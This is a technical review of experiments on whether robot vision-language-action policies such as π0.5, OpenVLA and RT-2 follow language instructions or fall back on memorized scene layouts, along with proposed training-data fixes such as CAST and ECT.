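Jiang and colleagues trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to identify the requested object from the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes were almost perfectly accurate before and after LIBERO fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned policies usually moved the scene's original target instead of the requested object. Jiang and colleagues call this a gap between what a policy encodes and what controls its behaviour.

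The probe result rules out one version of the first view, in which the network loses the request. It provides little evidence about grounding, because the probes received the average state of the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name. The probes would succeed equally well on a network that passed the word "milk" along without connecting it to a carton. Jiang and colleagues note that a successful readout shows neither that the policy uses the information nor that it has found the object.

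They also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action by adding up the attention-weighted information that the action tokens receive from it. In π0.5, instruction tokens supplied 26% to 28% on LIBERO and about 2% on RoboTwin, which they describe as weak. But a small share can determine what the policy does. The share barely varies across LIBERO, even though π0.5 can't tell the Goal tasks apart without its instruction and completes most of the Spatial and Long tasks with none. The measure also counts as image input anything the image tokens have already taken from the instruction.

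Replacing internal states is better evidence than reading them. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) did this in π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, with pairs of household objects. The experimenters copied states from one run into another in which the objects had traded places or the request was different. They scored the effect as

E = ⟨τ_patched − τ_original, τ_other − τ_original⟩ / ‖τ_other − τ_original‖²,

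where each τ is a predicted path of the gripper and τ_other is the path towards the other object. E is 0 if the copied states change nothing in that direction and 1 if they redirect the path completely.

In the early layers, the noun's hidden state determined which object the arm would reach for. Later text tokens, and in π0.5 also the image tokens, carried the object's location. Replacing what three neighbouring layers pass to π0.5's action expert gave an E above 0.7. So in these scenes π0.5 turned the object's name into its current location, and that location into a movement. The test covers only the first moment of an episode and doesn't include LIBERO's conflict between a familiar place and a new one.

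### Blocking two routes from the sentence to the arm

Zhang and colleagues created that conflict and then blocked connections between tokens. An instruction can affect π0.5's movements in two ways. Image tokens can attend to the words and action tokens can then attend to those image tokens, or the action tokens can attend to the words directly. The researchers blocked a connection by setting its score s_ij to minus infinity in every layer and at every step of generating the movement, which makes the weight w_ij zero. Blocking a connection does not change the camera image or the sentence.

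If π0.5 locates the moved object but doesn't use its location, blocking the route through the image tokens should have no effect. If it does use the location, blocking that route should reduce the number of correct reaches. If the words also steer the arm back to the object's old position through the direct route, blocking the direct route should increase that number. Here are the results for 200 episodes per condition, with the target swapped as before.

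| What the researchers blocked in π0.5 | Reached the moved object | Went to its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image tokens reading the sentence | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Action tokens reading the sentence | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the route through the image eliminated the correct reaches, and blocking the other route more than doubled them. π0.5 therefore does use the location of the named object, but the same instruction interferes with this when it arrives by the other route. Blocking both routes removed the extra reaches, so they depended on the route through the image.

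(The reaches are lower than the 42 reported above because of a stricter count. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the target on the suite's other usual target position, where the arm might go out of habit, so reaches there don't count. Completed tasks come from all five, which is why 81 can exceed 64.)

Two further results make it unlikely that a cut works merely by disturbing the network. When nothing had moved, π0.5 with the direct route blocked still reached its target in 199 of 200 episodes. Giving the action tokens a different sentence also had the same effect as giving them none. In a test with the alphabet soup as the target, the image tokens could attend to the correct instruction and the action tokens to an instruction for another object. Correct reaches rose from 21 to 41 of 50, and visits to the soup's old place fell from 29 to 9.

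In the orange juice task, the direct route alone could guide the gripper to a place. With the image tokens cut off from the sentence and the action tokens attending to a request for a second object, the gripper closed at that object's training place in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when the action tokens had no sentence either. The sentence retrieved a place, as the second view describes. However, the first cut shows that π0.5 also partly checks where the named object is, which that view denies.

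The two routes don't always correspond to grounding and shortcut. In π0, blocking the direct route had almost no effect, and the arm went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes, compared with 197 before. Blocking the route through the image tokens sent the arm to the suite's other usual target position in 72 of 200 episodes. So π0's image tokens apparently carry information about which of two memorized places to go to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the routes don't cleanly separate grounding from shortcut in π0.5 either, because its image tokens may also hold memorized places, and the word tokens that its action tokens attend to already contain information from the image.

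### Why most trials still fail

Even with the direct route cut, π0.5 completed the task in only 81 of 200 episodes. It reached correctly in 64, but only three of the five tasks, or 120 episodes, could count toward that total. In those 120, the cut raised correct reaches from 24% to 53%. Across all five tasks, it raised the number of episodes in which the gripper closed on the moved object from 43 to 104. A pull along the direct route does not explain why the gripper failed to do so in the other 96 episodes, nearly half the total.

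Some of the remainder does not depend on language. With both routes blocked, π0.5 still went to the old place 86 times, presumably because the scene resembles scenes in which targets were there. In other cases the network does fail to locate the object, as with the BBQ sauce, for which weakening the direct route brought no improvement.

Distance also affects whether the policy reaches the named object. In another set of scenes, Zhang and colleagues moved ten Object items around the table and tested the unmodified π0.5. It reached 179 of 200 targets that had moved less than 20 cm, 16 of 143 that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and none of the 246 that had moved farther. Attention from the object's name to a distant object stays high, but attention from the action tokens to that object drops as the gripper's distance from it grows. The network can thus register where the soup is while that information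 has little influence on a gripper already moving elsewhere.

### The same routes when nothing has moved

Shi and colleagues blocked similar connections in π0.5 on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. One of their cuts is broader than Zhang and colleagues' because it stops image and text tokens from attending to each other in either direction. Each figure comes from 200 episodes.

| Blocked in π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
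|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Action tokens reading the text | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| Exchange between image and text | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |

The Goal column is a problem for any account in which all retrieval takes the direct route from the words to the action tokens. π0.5 still told the ten Goal requests apart well when its action tokens couldn't attend to the words, but fell to chance when only the exchange between the words and the image was blocked. In that suite, the image tokens evidently carry the choice of task. They might encode where the named object is ("the bowl is here") or only which task was requested ("this is the bowl task"). The ordinary tasks can't distinguish these possibilities because no objects have been moved.

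In the Long column, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to zero, but blocking the direct route as well brought it back to 71.5%. With a blank instruction, π0.5 scored 71.6% on Long in *When Vision Overrides Language* and 56.6% when Grant and colleagues tested it. Missing information can't explain the zero, since removing more information raised success. More likely, words that the network has processed without the image are so unlike anything in training that they disrupt the action expert. Results from cuts in general therefore call for caution, and Shi and colleagues describe theirs as tests of what is necessary under one particular intervention.

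OpenVLA responds differently. Its image patches come before the instruction, and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so its image tokens carry no information about the instruction. Any grounding has to happen in the text tokens. Blocking the action tokens' access to the text reduced success to 0% in all four suites, including Object, where its successor OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs an instruction. Part of the drop may therefore again come from disrupting the network.

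Shi and colleagues also traced how robot training rearranges each network's internal states. They used centred kernel alignment, which compares two sets of states X and Y for the same inputs:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

A value near 1 means that the inputs keep their positions relative to one another. In π0.5 the text states changed most, and in OpenVLA the visual and combined states did. The OpenVLA result fits the visual losses that Kachaev and colleagues report. But such a measure is little evidence about grounding, because π0.5 is also the policy that still locates named objects after they are moved.

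The tests with edited instructions are the weakest part of the paper's evidence. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" cut success from 75% to 30%, while other substitutions had little effect. The paper concludes that language has a real but limited influence. But a success rate alone doesn't show whether the arm went for the frying pan, went somewhere else, or reached for the moka pot and mishandled it.

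### Different policies, different faults

On Object scenes, OpenVLA-OFT fits the view that policies ignore language, and the object names in its instructions no longer single out anything in the image. π0 best fits pure retrieval, because the sentence determines a place and neither cut made the arm find an object that had moved. π0.5 also retrieves places, but this competes with a weaker, working ability to locate the object. Grant and colleagues also found large differences between architectures. Activations recorded during another task almost always took over the arm in π0.5, but did so only 57.0% of the time in GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% in SmolVLA.

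The data view explains why both habits survive in π0.5. In familiar scenes, the object is in its remembered place, so either finding the object or going to that place is usually enough. With the image tokens cut off from the sentence, π0.5 still reached 213 of 250 targets that hadn't moved. But LIBERO's demonstrations can't explain why π0 and π0.5 differ, since both trained on them, so the data view also has to include the earlier, broader training.

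Whether grounding is lost or overruled affects how well a run-time correction works. Zhang and colleagues built one, Pathway-Separated Guidance, from their two cuts. It more than doubled how often π0.5 reached for moved Object targets, but with it π0 made only 6 such reaches in 500 episodes.

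## Whether the failures appear in broadly trained policies and on real robots

Physical Intelligence, which built π0.5, reports that the model chose the object named in the instruction in 86% of trials in unfamiliar kitchens. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, the model touched the requested object in only 30.8% of LIBERO-CF episodes. Most of the policies in the experiments so far had also been narrowly fine-tuned, so the failures might come from that step and not from VLAs in general.

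Two earlier results are evidence that fine-tuning alone doesn't cause the failures. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues' three broadly trained policies reached for a Coke can when the instruction named a spoon. According to Zhang and colleagues, π0 had stopped directing attention from an object's name to the moved object before it was trained on any LIBERO demonstrations. But simulated images may be unfamiliar to a policy trained on real ones, so tests on real robots matter.

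A success rate on a real robot is evidence about whether the policy follows instructions only if the robot could have done a different task in the same scene. As on the LIBERO suites, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed nearly every time when the scene has one obvious task, but it can only guess when several tasks are possible.

### RT-2 and concepts missing from the robot data

Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained RT-2 on web images and text alongside robot demonstrations so that it would retain concepts the demonstrations didn't show. Robot data made up about half of the training mixture for the 55-billion-parameter version and two thirds for the 12-billion-parameter version. They then gave a real robot instructions involving such concepts, like moving a banana "near the sum of two plus one" or a can to the person with glasses. They ran 38 such instructions five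 times on each model. Separate tests used objects that were not in the robot data.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, 55 billion | RT-2, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| Reasoning | 16% | 46% | 43% |
| Recognizing people | 20% | 53% | 43% |
| New objects, easier | 31% | 70% | 84% |
| New objects, harder | 43% | 62% | 76% |

RT-1, the predecessor, learned from the same robot data but did not start from a network pretrained on images and text.

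In one group of symbol tests, the robot had to move a Coke can near an X, a 3 or a Y. RT-1 succeeded in 4 of 15 trials, no better than choosing among the three symbols at random, and the larger RT-2 succeeded in 14. The robot data contained no such symbols, so RT-2 can't have reached that score by memorizing a place for each one. The results for new objects are weaker evidence because they depend on grasping as well as recognition. Also, "pick chew toy" doesn't test the effect of language if the toy is the only object on the counter.

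Keeping the web data in the mixture raised the 55-billion-parameter version's average on new objects, backgrounds and rooms from 52% to 63%, and a 5-billion-parameter version's from 42% to 44%. Most of those tests concern appearance, so the gain doesn't measure language following.

All but one of the failures that Brohan and colleagues list for RT-2 are failures of movement; the exception is reasoning with several layers of indirection. RT-2 did poorly at grasping objects by a particular part, such as a handle, at motions absent from the demonstrations, such as wiping with a towel, and at precise motions, such as folding. In a pushing task, it went to the right object, a pen, but the pen rolled off the table.

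RT-2's training data could explain why its actions depend on the instruction. Its demonstrations come from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen for 17 months, and the skills include picking things up, knocking them over, standing them upright and moving them near other things. Seeing a can on a counter probably wasn't enough to predict which of these the operator was about to do.

### Asking OpenVLA for two things in the same scene

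*OpenVLA* comes closer to testing a swapped instruction. The researchers set out two objects at a sink, asked a real robot arm for one, then restored the same starting state and asked for the other. Each policy made ten attempts per pair, five for each object, and earned half a point for moving towards the right object without finishing the task.

| Pair of requests | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
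|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplant or red bottle into the pot | 2.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Lift the cheese or the chili pepper | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Blue or pink cup onto the plate | 5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Total out of 30 | 9 | 12 | 25.5 | 27 |

A policy that ignores the words behaves the same way after both requests, so its expected total score is at most 15 points. OpenVLA scored 27, and RT-2-X, a later version of RT-2, scored 25.5. There were only thirty trials, and OpenVLA's developers were testing their own model, but both scores are too far above 15 to be luck.

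RT-1-X and Octo are much smaller policies that did not start from a pretrained image-and-text model. According to the researchers, they often handled the wrong object, especially with distractors present, and sometimes waved the arm aimlessly. Their total scores alone wouldn't reveal these errors, since a policy that always reached for the right object but couldn't grasp it would also score low.

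OpenVLA's training data included demonstrations from this sink, but in all of them the gripper started directly above the object it had to move, so a policy could infer the task from the starting position. In the paired tests the arm started from a fixed point, so a policy that had learned to grasp whatever lay beneath it would have failed. OpenVLA probably learned to look for the named object from demonstrations in other places, some of which started with the gripper farther from the object.

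While designing the policy, the researchers compared two pretrained image-and-text models, IDEFICS-1 and LLaVA, as its starting point. After training on the same robot demonstrations, the two policies did about equally well when the scene contained one object. When it contained several, the LLaVA policy's success rate was 35 percentage points higher, averaged over five tasks. Tests with single objects would not have revealed this difference. The difference also shows that the demonstrations did not alone determine the success rate, since both policies were trained on the same ones.

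Tests on a second robot show a similar contrast. When a Coke can stood alone on a platform, RT-1-X, RT-2-X and OpenVLA each picked it up five times out of five. When they had to move the can to Taylor Swift's photograph, with pictures of two other celebrities beside it, they succeeded two, three and two times out of five, respectively. Picking a photograph at random would give one or two successes, so these trials are no evidence that any of the policies recognized the name.

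OpenVLA still followed instructions after fine-tuning on a small dataset of 45 to 150 demonstrations, in tasks where three objects lay on the table in random combinations and the instruction named one of them. Diffusion Policy, which learns only from the new demonstrations, matched or beat OpenVLA on some tasks with a single instruction but did worse when the instruction had to select an object. OpenVLA was the only method to reach at least 50% on every task. The loss of instruction following on LIBERO may therefore depend less on the number of demonstrations than on whether each scene comes with only one instruction.

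Other researchers saw OpenVLA fail in a very similar setting. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025), OpenVLA and π0 often reached for the closest object, such as a carrot when the instruction named a knife. The researchers ran 25 trials per task and model on a real arm. They had trained both policies from the underlying image-and-text models on Bridge data alone, so their OpenVLA had seen far fewer demonstrations than the released one. Both policies were also baselines for the researchers' own method, which gave them less reason to make the baselines perform as well as possible. Still, the result shows that policies can reach for the wrong object on real robots as well as in simulation.

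### π0.5 in unfamiliar kitchens

Black and colleagues designed their language test so that taking the nearest object wouldn't help. In two kitchen scenes new to π0.5, they placed five objects in front of the robot and asked it to put one of them in a drawer or a sink. The requested object was always the farthest away. They estimate that a policy unable to interpret the request would choose correctly about 20% of the time. Some trials used new examples of familiar kinds of object, such as scissors and tongs, and others used kinds absent from the training data, such as a funnel and safety goggles.

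Physical Intelligence reports how often the robot chose the requested object and how often it completed the task, for the full model and for versions trained without part of the data.

| Training data | Familiar kinds: chose it | Familiar kinds: completed | New kinds: chose it | New kinds: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
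| Without other robots in laboratories | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary arms in many settings | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The full model almost always finished the task once it had chosen the right object (0.83 / 0.86 ≈ 97%). Web data did not affect how well the model chose among familiar kinds of object, but it helped with new ones. Robot data from many settings mattered more. Without it, the robot chose the right new object in only 33% of trials, not far above chance. This qualifies the suggestion that web data explains why π0.5 could still locate named objects when π0 no longer could.

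Black and colleagues also varied the number of places where they had recorded the mobile robot's demonstrations, from 3 to 104, while keeping the amount of data seen in training the same. Language following improved steadily with the number of places, which fits the data view. But π0.5 followed language far better than a π0 trained on the same robot data. The researchers attribute this to training on movements encoded as tokens, so the way a policy learns seems to matter too.

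The company was testing its own model. The requested object was also always the farthest, so a policy that always chose the farthest object would have scored 100% without using the instructions. π0.5's training probably did not teach it to do this, and such a bias would be hard to reconcile with the 33% in the last row. But requesting each of the five objects in an unchanged layout would have ruled it out.

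The contrast with LIBERO-CF could also arise because the kitchens were new, so no usual task competed with the request as one did in LIBERO-CF's familiar layouts. A broadly trained π0.5 might still do the usual chore instead of the requested one in a kitchen where its demonstrations had repeatedly shown that chore.

### Tests by other groups

In their main comparison, Gao and colleagues tested three open policies in 885 trials on a real arm. They had trained the policies on Bridge data plus 10 or 50 demonstrations of each basic task in the test scene, which is between broad training and narrow fine-tuning. All three policies were mostly weak when the instruction used new wording. Replacing a language model of half a billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised the average on language changes from 18% to 35%, but with so few conditions the difference could be chance (p = 0.10).

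These rewordings did not change the required movement, so the weak scores suggest that words affect these policies on a real arm, but often in the wrong way.

Gao and colleagues ran another 390 trials on a two-armed robot with three policies, including Gemini Robotics On-Device, a closed model from Google DeepMind, where three of the researchers worked. The Google model made the most progress on the tasks. It still worked when the instructions were translated into another language, while the other two policies almost always failed. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 also did worse than the Google model with translated instructions on LIBERO-Goal. But the study varied things like lighting, wording and object positions, and never gave the robot a different task in the same scene, so a policy could also have handled the translations by ignoring them and inferring the task from the scene.

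*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on real robots. Evaluators at seven universities set up any scene they liked, wrote an instruction, and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. They then ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 episodes across 612 tasks. All seven policies had been trained on DROID, a large and varied collection of real demonstrations, and received no further training for the evaluators' scenes.

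π0-FAST-DROID, the strongest of them, often followed colours and locations, for example when it had to put a blue cup into a yellow bowl. It even left out the red items when an instruction misspelled "non-red". But it also confused objects of similar colour or shape, and it moved when the instruction was to do absolutely nothing. In one comparison, both policies picked up a cup that they should have pushed, which is what noun lock-in would look like on a real robot. Policies that output movements as tokens followed instructions more precisely than those that use flow matching, in line with Black and colleagues' result.

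These observations are useful but hard to turn into a failure rate. A language model compiled the report on π0-FAST-DROID from the evaluators' comments, so it consists largely of examples. Some of the researchers had also helped to develop π0-FAST, although the blind comparisons limit any bias. The main obstacle is that the evaluators compared different policies on the same scene and request. Measuring language following would require giving the same policy different requests in the same scene.

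### The models of 2026

Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.7* (2026) describes the model as following new commands and performing tasks absent from its training data. The accompanying paper includes experiments on language following with several kinds of robot, but here too the company is testing its own model.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with 80% success on a two-armed industrial robot, although it had no folding demonstrations from that robot. This is impressive transfer between robots, but it has little to do with language, because folding is the obvious thing to do when there is a T-shirt on the table and little else.

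π0.7 also complicates any test of instructions. While the robot works, a second network generates pictures of intermediate goals for it. If such a picture shows the scissors in the drawer, the arm can follow the picture. An experimenter who changed the request would then need to check whether the picture had changed with it, since a wrong choice could originate in either network.

Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 almost never succeeded when Chen and colleagues swapped objects on LIBERO. Both this policy and the π0.5 policy tested there were fitted to the benchmark, so their results may not hold for the broadly trained weights.

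Larger comparisons of recent models still rely on simulators. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) assessed 12 trained models from four families in October 2026. All their newly audited results come from RoboTwin, where the opening image almost always identifies the task. One of the four families receives the task in visual form, without a language instruction. For LIBERO, RoboCasa and CALVIN, they trained a separate model on each benchmark's data. Such scores can help someone choose a model for a known task, but they can't show whether the model would perform a different task when instructed.

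### A test that could decide

A decisive test would use a released, broadly trained policy, with no fine-tuning for the test, on a type of robot included in its training data. The experimenters would put five ordinary objects on a table in a room that was not in that data. They would ask for each object in turn, restoring the same layout every time, then shuffle the objects and repeat. Ten layouts make 50 trials, and a policy that ignores the instructions would get at most ten right on average. The grounding rate would matter more than the success rate, because an untuned policy may handle unfamiliar objects clumsily.

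The errors would help to tell a scene shortcut from an instruction shortcut, as in Zhang and colleagues' test with three possible places. The new requests would expose a scene shortcut, and the shuffles would expose an instruction shortcut.

RoboArena's evaluators could run this test with a small change to their procedure, by giving the same policy a new request before anyone moves the objects. Getting the right policy is harder. Hugging Face's public implementation, *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, generates movements by flow matching but lacks the part that predicts subtasks, which the original developers had not released. If it failed the test, the system that Physical Intelligence tested in its kitchens might not fail in the same way. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has also offered its latest models through a trial service that customers can connect to their own robots. Outsiders could use it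 for this test if they can run a model without fine-tuning it first.

To test whether narrow fine-tuning causes the failures, the experimenters would then fine-tune one copy of the same weights on demonstrations with one task per scene, and a second copy on equally many demonstrations with several tasks per scene. They would repeat the 50 trials with both copies. If only the first copy stopped following the requests, the cause would be the pairing of each scene with a single task, not fine-tuning itself.

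## Training data that make both the sentence and the scene necessary

Several research groups have run partial versions of that comparison by changing the demonstrations and repeating the tests. If the demonstrations cause the failures, changing them should fix the failures, and which ones go away should depend on how the demonstrations are changed.

Suppose soup and butter are on a table, one on the left and one on the right, and the robot can receive either of two instructions. Each cell shows the movement the robot must make.

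| Instruction | Soup left, butter right | Butter left, soup right |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the soup in the basket" | Reach left | Reach right |
| "Put the butter in the basket" | Reach right | Reach left |

If the demonstrations cover only one column, as in LIBERO-Goal, the scene never changes and the sentence alone determines the movement. If they cover only one row, the policy has to look at the scene but needn't read the sentence. With all four cells in equal numbers, knowing only the sentence leaves one bit of uncertainty about the movement, and so does knowing only the scene:

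H(a | l) = H(a | o) = 1 bit, while H(a | l, o) = 0.

Some researchers have extended the training data by adding more requests for the same scene, and others by adding more layouts for the same request.

### One scene, several requests

In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) added new instructions to existing data without recording new demonstrations. Suppose a recording shows an arm putting corn in a pot, with a plate nearby. From the image and the original instruction, a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generates an instruction for something else the robot could have done, such as putting the corn on the plate. A second model converts this into a short command for the next step, and a policy already trained on such commands outputs the movement. The new instruction and movement are then paired with the original image and added to the training data. This produced 500,000 alternatives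 from the 60,000 demonstrations in the Bridge dataset.

Their justification uses the same quantity as Lian and colleagues' argument about redundancy, the information that sentence and movement share once the scene is known. If c is the short command, and the movement determines it, then

I(l; a | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | l, o).

When four commands are equally common for an image and each sentence goes with only one of them, the right-hand side is 2 bits, and a policy that ignores the sentence can no longer fit the data.

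Glossop and colleagues trained two otherwise identical policies, with and without the alternatives, and gave each six tasks on a real WidowX arm.

| Scene | Original labels only | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Only the objects needed for the task | 32 of 60 | 35 of 60 |
| Other objects added | 19 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

The alternatives helped mainly when the scene left the robot a choice, which suggests that they improved its use of language rather than its grasping. The gain of 27 points may be slightly too high, because the individual task results add up to 32 successes in the last cell, not 35, which would make the gain 22 points.

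With other objects present, the policy trained on the original labels followed the instruction to put a mushroom on the plate in 8 of 10 trials, but never followed instructions to put it in the pot or on the cloth. The policy seems to have defaulted to the plate, although the researchers describe it as wavering between options. When trained with the alternatives, it succeeded in 4 trials for the plate, 8 for the pot and 2 for the cloth.

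They also tested the method on a wheeled Kobuki robot with 27 navigation instructions, such as moving along a wall. They again report a gain of 27 points, though the trial counts (68 and 23 successes out of 135) give 33. Human judges found only about 70% of the alternative navigation labels correct, and some of the invented movements would have ended in a collision, but the labels still improved the policy.

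In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes in which several objects can be picked up and only the instruction identifies the right one. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations per task, then tested it on new examples of familiar kinds of object, with six objects in each scene. The model reached the requested object in 74% of episodes. When they kept the scene the same and asked for another visible object, it reached that one in 72%. π0.5 can therefore still respond to a changed request after fine-tuning on a small dataset.

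With a blank instruction, π0.5 still reached some object in every episode and lifted one in 64%. The instruction determined which object the arm went for, but not whether it went for one. This would be expected if the behavior came from the training data, since every demonstration shows the robot picking something up. But the training data can't be the only factor, because π0 reached the requested object in just 34% of episodes after the same training, in a similar test with familiar objects. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a comparison policy on scenes with one obvious target, so their result shows what is possible with data that make both the sentence and the scene necessary, but not how much those data contribute.

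### Retraining on LangGap's new requests

Hou and Zhao retrained π0.5 on some of the tasks they had used to diagnose its failures. They wrote programs to demonstrate the new requests in the original LIBERO layouts, and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on one consumer graphics card, with eight examples per update.

| Training tasks | Tested on | Original π0.5 | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
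| One new task | That task | 3.75% | 90% |
| One original and five new Spatial tasks | The five new tasks | 0% | 28% |
| All 40 original tasks and the same five | The five new tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new tasks from three suites | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| All 40 original tasks and the same 16 | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The paper attributes the 90% to memorization rather than language understanding. This is reasonable, because a policy trained on a single task needs no instruction. The paper explains the drop from 28% to 4% as dilution by the official demonstrations, and concludes that current VLAs have a fundamental difficulty with varied instructions.

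That conclusion is too strong for such a small set-up. The retrained policies were tested on the same tasks they were trained on, so the low scores mean they failed to learn those tasks. π0.5 completes about 97% of the ten Goal tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, so it can learn several tasks in one scene. The poor results may come from the restricted fine-tuning, the tiny batches or the scripted demonstrations.

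The number of updates on the new tasks may also explain much of the dilution. Both Spatial runs lasted 200,000 updates. If each task contributed equally, the five new tasks made up five sixths of the examples in the small run but only a ninth in the large one, so the policy trained on them about 7.5 times less in the large run. Hou and Zhao would need to give the new tasks the same number of updates in both runs to show that the official demonstrations do any further harm.

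The scores are also imprecise because each comes from few episodes. The 90% is nine successes in ten episodes, the 28% is 14 in 50, and the 4% is 2 in 50. The difference between 28% and 4% is still too large to be chance variation between episodes. In the six-task run, π0.5 also completed 10% to 40% of episodes with a new destination, compared with none before retraining, so it could learn to act on the destination to some extent.

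### One request, several layouts

Chen and colleagues hold the instruction fixed and change the scene. For Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), they take a LIBERO demonstration, reflect the object positions and the gripper's path across the table, and have a controller replay the reflected path in a simulator. If the task succeeds, they add the new recording to the training data with the original instruction. The robot stays where it is, so its joints must move differently to follow the reflected path.

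They also train on each original together with its reflected partner. With L_θ as the usual imitation loss, o and a as the original observation and movement, and o′ and a′ as the reflected ones, the paired loss is

L_ECT = E[ L_θ(o, l, a) + L_θ(o′, l, a′) ].

The paired loss applies the usual loss to both demonstrations in each update, so the policy has to fit two movements for the same sentence at once. No term in the loss rewards the policy for using the scene.

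The main comparison keeps π0.5's language model frozen and uses the same number of updates and batch size for all policies. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Suite | Swapped positions, standard | Swapped positions, ECT | Changed request, standard | Changed request, ECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7% | 74.4% | 22.3% | 22.1% |
| Object | 38.3% | 70.8% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
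| Goal | 41.3% | 55.5% | 20.6% | 35.7% |
| Long | 12.7% | 34.7% | 19.5% | 22.5% |
| Average | 36% | 59% | 21% | 28% |

Most of the improvement on swapped positions comes from the additional demonstrations. They raise the average to 56% on their own, and the paired loss adds about three points. Even in the closest match between a swapped layout and a reflected one, the objects' positions differed by 6.4 cm on average, so the policy hadn't simply trained on the test layouts.

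The paired loss made a larger difference on CALVIN, whose original demonstrations already contain the same instructions in differently arranged scenes. With no new data, pairing these demonstrations raised π0.5's rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%. Each figure comes from a single training run. It is unclear why pairing helps, because it changes which examples appear together, how often the policy sees each one, and the random noise they share.

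GR00T N1.7 benefited less than π0.5. After training on the reflected demonstrations from all four suites, its average success with swapped positions rose from 0.9% to 19.7%, and it reached only 7% on Object. This may be partly because its vision encoder stayed frozen, while π0.5's did not.

### When the camera doesn't show the difference

Chen and colleagues first tried reflecting the Object scenes from front to back, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Success was 93% when they reflected the scenes from left to right, and 97% when they combined the front-to-back reflection with a shift of the objects.

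Their explanation is that the front-to-back reflection requires a different reach but leaves the most prominent landmarks in similar parts of the camera image. When the sentence is the same and the network can hardly tell the two images apart, the policy has no basis for choosing between the two movements. So the scenes in a useful pair of demonstrations have to look different as well as require different movements.

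The recovery after adding a shift supports this explanation. But the named item had also moved in the front-to-back scenes, so its position would have been a cue for a policy that located it. The failure may also indicate that the policy was recognizing the general layout rather than locating the item. Avoiding the confusing reflections was not enough to make the policy locate the item. In these preliminary runs on the Object suite alone, success with swapped positions never exceeded 12%, so the later improvement also depended on the broader training set or the different fine-tuning recipe.

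*CaPtain* (2026), a study of robot agents that mark points in an image, provides more direct evidence that nearly fixed layouts stop a model from using the image. In the official LIBERO starting positions, an object's location typically varies by only about 1.4 cm. For models fine-tuned mostly on these positions, replacing the image didn't change how probable the coordinates were, so the models output the same coordinates for a task whatever the image showed. When the researchers increased the variation to about 15 cm, mixed the suites and changed the lighting, camera and materials, the coordinates depended on the current image.

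### Why changed requests improved less

ECT never changes the requested task, so it does little to teach a policy which words matter. A reflected Object scene is still paired with only one request, which a policy can infer from the reflected layout just as it could from the original.

Goal is an exception because its ten tasks share both the original scene and the reflected ones. Its training data now contain several requests in each layout and several layouts for each request, like the four cells in the table above. Goal improved most on changed requests. But Object improved by eight points without several requests per scene, so having them can't fully explain the improvement.

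On the Spatial tasks, when Chen and colleagues changed only the destination in the instruction, the official π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 trials, while the ECT policy did so in 3 of 30. When they replaced the word "bowl" with the name of another object, both policies still picked up the bowl. The training data show places such as the plate and the stove in different positions, but every Spatial instruction names the same black bowl. The ECT policy had therefore become more sensitive to the destination, which the new demonstrations made useful, but its failure to complete the original placement doesn't mean that it reached the new destination.

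The fine-tuning recipe affected success on changed Spatial requests more than ECT did. The official policy, whose language model was also trained, completed 53.0% of them, while the standard policy with a frozen language model completed 22.3%. ECT improved neither figure by as much as one percentage point.

### A real arm with the same number of demonstrations

In the simulated experiments, the ECT policies were trained on more demonstrations than the standard ones. Chen and colleagues removed that advantage in a test on a real UR5e arm. They placed a Coke can, a coffee can, a milk candy and a purple cube on a table and asked the robot to put one of them in a box. They trained every policy on 400 demonstrations, 100 for each object. The standard policy's demonstrations all used one layout, while the ECT policies' demonstrations covered four layouts, with 25 per object in each.

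| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| New positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| New white coffee can in new positions | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Coffee can and Coke can swapped | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

One of the four training layouts already had the two cans in their swapped positions, so the researchers trained separate ECT policies without that layout for the last test.

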